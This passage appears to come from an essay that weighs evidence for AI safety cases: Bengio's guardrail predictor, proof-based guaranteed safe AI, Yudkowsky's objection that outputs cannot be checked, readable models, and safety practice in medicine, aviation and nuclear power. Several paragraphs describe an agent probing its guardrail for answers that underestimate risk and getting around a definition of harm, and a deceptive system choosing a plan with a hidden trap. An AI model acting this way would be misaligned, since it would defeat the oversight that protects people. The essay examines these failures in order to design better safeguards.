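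An agent that looks for weaknesses in its guardrail is the hardest test. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a policy much smarter than its guardrail could find situations where the guardrail gives the wrong answer, as people do when they trick chatbots into breaking their rules. He again answers that the system should reject questions it can't answer reliably. He is also working on an agent built from the same predictor, so that the agent and the predictor would not compete.

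The formal guarantee doesn't cover an agent that searches for questions where the network underestimates risk. Under the guarantee, a network with enough training will rarely put a risk below 1 percent when the ideal reasoner would put it above 2 percent, but "rarely" refers to a fixed mix of questions. The agent's search changes that mix, and Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries out of their argument. Spot-checks have the same weakness against such an agent.

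Blocking isn't always safe either. The rule depends on withholding an answer being the cautious choice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent runs a power grid during a storm, a guardrail that blocks every uncertain action could cause a blackout. Operators would need a fallback that is safe by itself, such as handing control to engineers, and the safety case would have to show that the fallback works.

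People also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that held up against a determined optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests, but that theirs need not be so good because the predictor isn't trained to get around it. That is reasonable for the predictor, but the agent that the guardrail checks may well have been trained in a way that leads it to get around the definition.

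Partial inspection therefore supports a guardrail much less well than it supports advice to scientists. A guardrail must be accurate in the worst case, and none of the methods can measure worst-case accuracy. One that blocks 99 percent of harmful plans would still be a large improvement over running the same agent without a guardrail, but showing that a guardrail is worth adding does not show that the agent is safe with it.

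### Proofs about a model of the world

Another group of researchers wants to replace estimates with proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

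A proof covers every case in the model, including the one an adversary would pick, and a small program can check it no matter how large the AI is. Proof is therefore the most direct answer to an agent that searches for weaknesses. It also means that people have to understand only the world model and the specification, not the AI.

Some machines can be checked against a short theory. Researchers have checked ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision, against a few equations describing how two aircraft move up and down. An engineer can read those equations in an afternoon. The researchers found situations where the system's advice conflicted with their safety theorem.

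When the world model is a theory of a million statements, the original problem comes back. Let M be the statement that the world model is right in every respect that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | M) + P(M is false)

A proof can make the first term one in a billion, but if there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a critical error, the total is still about 1 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the model is the difficult part, and they grade the ways of building one. One of the stronger grades requires human experts to audit a causal model in full, which by definition they cannot do for an unsurveyable theory. In a weaker grade, people test an AI that generates causal models by querying whether it gives enough credence to models scientists have already proposed, and this test has the same limits as other queries.

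In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need accurate laws and detailed measurements of the starting conditions. He wrote that people have neither for something as complicated as a human body, and he doubted that AI would soon supply them. His argument is persuasive when applied to proofs that a drug or a virus will be harmless.

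This argument is less persuasive for rough, cautious models, such as one that gives only the maximum amount by which each of thirty drugs can raise blood potassium. A specialist can judge each of those limits, so the proof may depend on thirty statements rather than a million. But a cautious model rules out many harmless things, and it still can't include a danger that nobody knows about.

### Can people check a decisive output?

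AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that even reading an AI's output in full can't show whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect through a world that people understand only in part. He concludes that no output of a superhuman system is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. He has used the example of medieval engineers who receive complete drawings of an air conditioner. They could have built the machine, but they would not have known that it would blow cold air, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature.

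On this view, the length of a theory hardly matters. People could read and agree with all one million statements and still be unable to foresee what happens when they act on the answer, even if that answer is only a page long.

One reply is that checking an idea is often easier than inventing it. Mathematicians can verify proofs they could never have found, and the medieval engineers could have built one air conditioner and felt whether the air came out cold. This reply works when a small, safe trial shows what the full-scale action would do. But Yudkowsky's argument is about actions that can't be tried first, and it is hard to see how partial inspection could establish that such an action is safe.

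Yudkowsky's argument is also strongest against a system that has goals. Among the many plans that look good to a human reviewer, a deceptive system can pick the one with a hidden trap. A system without goals makes mistakes, but it doesn't choose the ones that people are least able to see. If the AI has no goals, unforeseen consequences are accidents of the kind that people already risk with new technology. His objection therefore makes the safety case depend even more on the claim that the AI has no goals, which is the claim that inspection supports least.

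People who want AI for modest purposes can accept much of what Yudkowsky says. They can check an AI's choice of compounds for a laboratory because that choice isn't decisive. Yudkowsky would answer that such uses don't prevent somebody else from building a dangerous system. That is true, and it is a reason to want more than a safe adviser.

### Keeping the theory short enough to read

Developers could avoid the whole problem by limiting the system to theories that people can read. What this costs depends on the subject.

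A project in the 1990s compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the best neural network correctly identified the one who died about 86 percent of the time. A simple formula was right about 77 percent of the time. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Following the rule and sending them home could have killed them. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they chose the less accurate formula because they could see what was in it.

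A doctor noticed that rule by reading. No query against past records would have exposed it, since the records supported it. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, and in 2015 he and his colleagues built a readable model of the same problem from a few dozen graphs. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. For a narrow question with a few dozen inputs, a readable model may sacrifice almost no accuracy.

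For broad knowledge the cost is larger. Suppose each question needs one of the million statements, and that the second most useful statement comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Many things people look up follow roughly this pattern. If the developers keep only the most useful statements, the theory covers this much:

| Statements kept | Time to read them once | Share of questions covered |
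|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 52% |
| 10,000 | 170 hours | 68% |
| 100,000 | 1,670 hours | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,700 hours | 100% |

A short theory that a specialist has read in full might be useful to a doctor even if it correctly answers only half of all medical questions, but the other half includes the rare cases, such as a painkiller that kills people with an enzyme deficiency. If the theory declines to answer those questions, it is less useful but no less safe. If it gives the answer that suits the average patient, some patients will die even though a careful reader approved every statement in it.

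In some fields, no readable theory is nearly as accurate as an AI model. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far more accurate than any book of rules people could write. A short theory would also be inadequate for some guardrails, because a guardrail has to cover whatever the agent it monitors can do. A thousand statements might be enough for a warehouse robot but not for a general-purpose agent.

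### What other industries accept as evidence

Regulators often approve drugs without knowing how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, and scientists still disagree about how it works. Regulators ask mainly for trials that show what a drug does to patients. By the rule of three, a trial in which 3,000 patients take the drug without a certain injury shows only that the injury affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. Regulators accept this because doctors keep reporting injuries after approval and a manufacturer can withdraw the drug, as Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after evidence that it caused heart attacks. This standard suits an AI that advises scientists but not a guardrail against disasters, because withdrawing the guardrail after its first failure could be too late.

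Aviation takes almost the opposite approach. Engineers can't show by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators look at how the company developed the software. For the most critical programs, the company has to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, show that tests have exercised it, and have someone other than its author review the work. At least one engineer has understood each part of the program, though no one understands all of it.

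People could apply the aviation standard to the theory in the running example. If an expert needs an hour to judge each statement against the evidence, judging all million statements takes a million hours, or about 500 experts working for a year. At $150 an hour this costs $150 million, while a new airliner costs many billions to develop. Nobody would pay that to check a theory for choosing compounds, but it is affordable for a guardrail on the most capable agents. The experts would still miss some errors and most conflicts between distant statements. A larger difficulty is that the developers might replace the theory before the experts had finished. LawZero's current design would not give them a fixed theory to judge.

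Nuclear engineers add a different kind of protection by backing up one safety system with another. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, computers shut down the reactor in an emergency, and a separate system built from simpler, non-programmable hardware can also shut it down. If the systems failed independently and each failed once in 1,000 emergencies, both would fail once in a million. An unsurveyable theory could have a similar backup, such as a list of doses and substances that no approved action may involve, which one person could read in a day. The list would not account for enzyme deficiencies, but it would stop the release of a nerve agent even if the theory classified it as a solvent.

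These industries also show how a safety case can go wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. They had left over 40 percent of the hazards open and over 30 percent unclassified, and the people who should have objected had not read the documents carefully. A company whose theory is too large to read in full could easily make the same assumption after three million queries found no problems.
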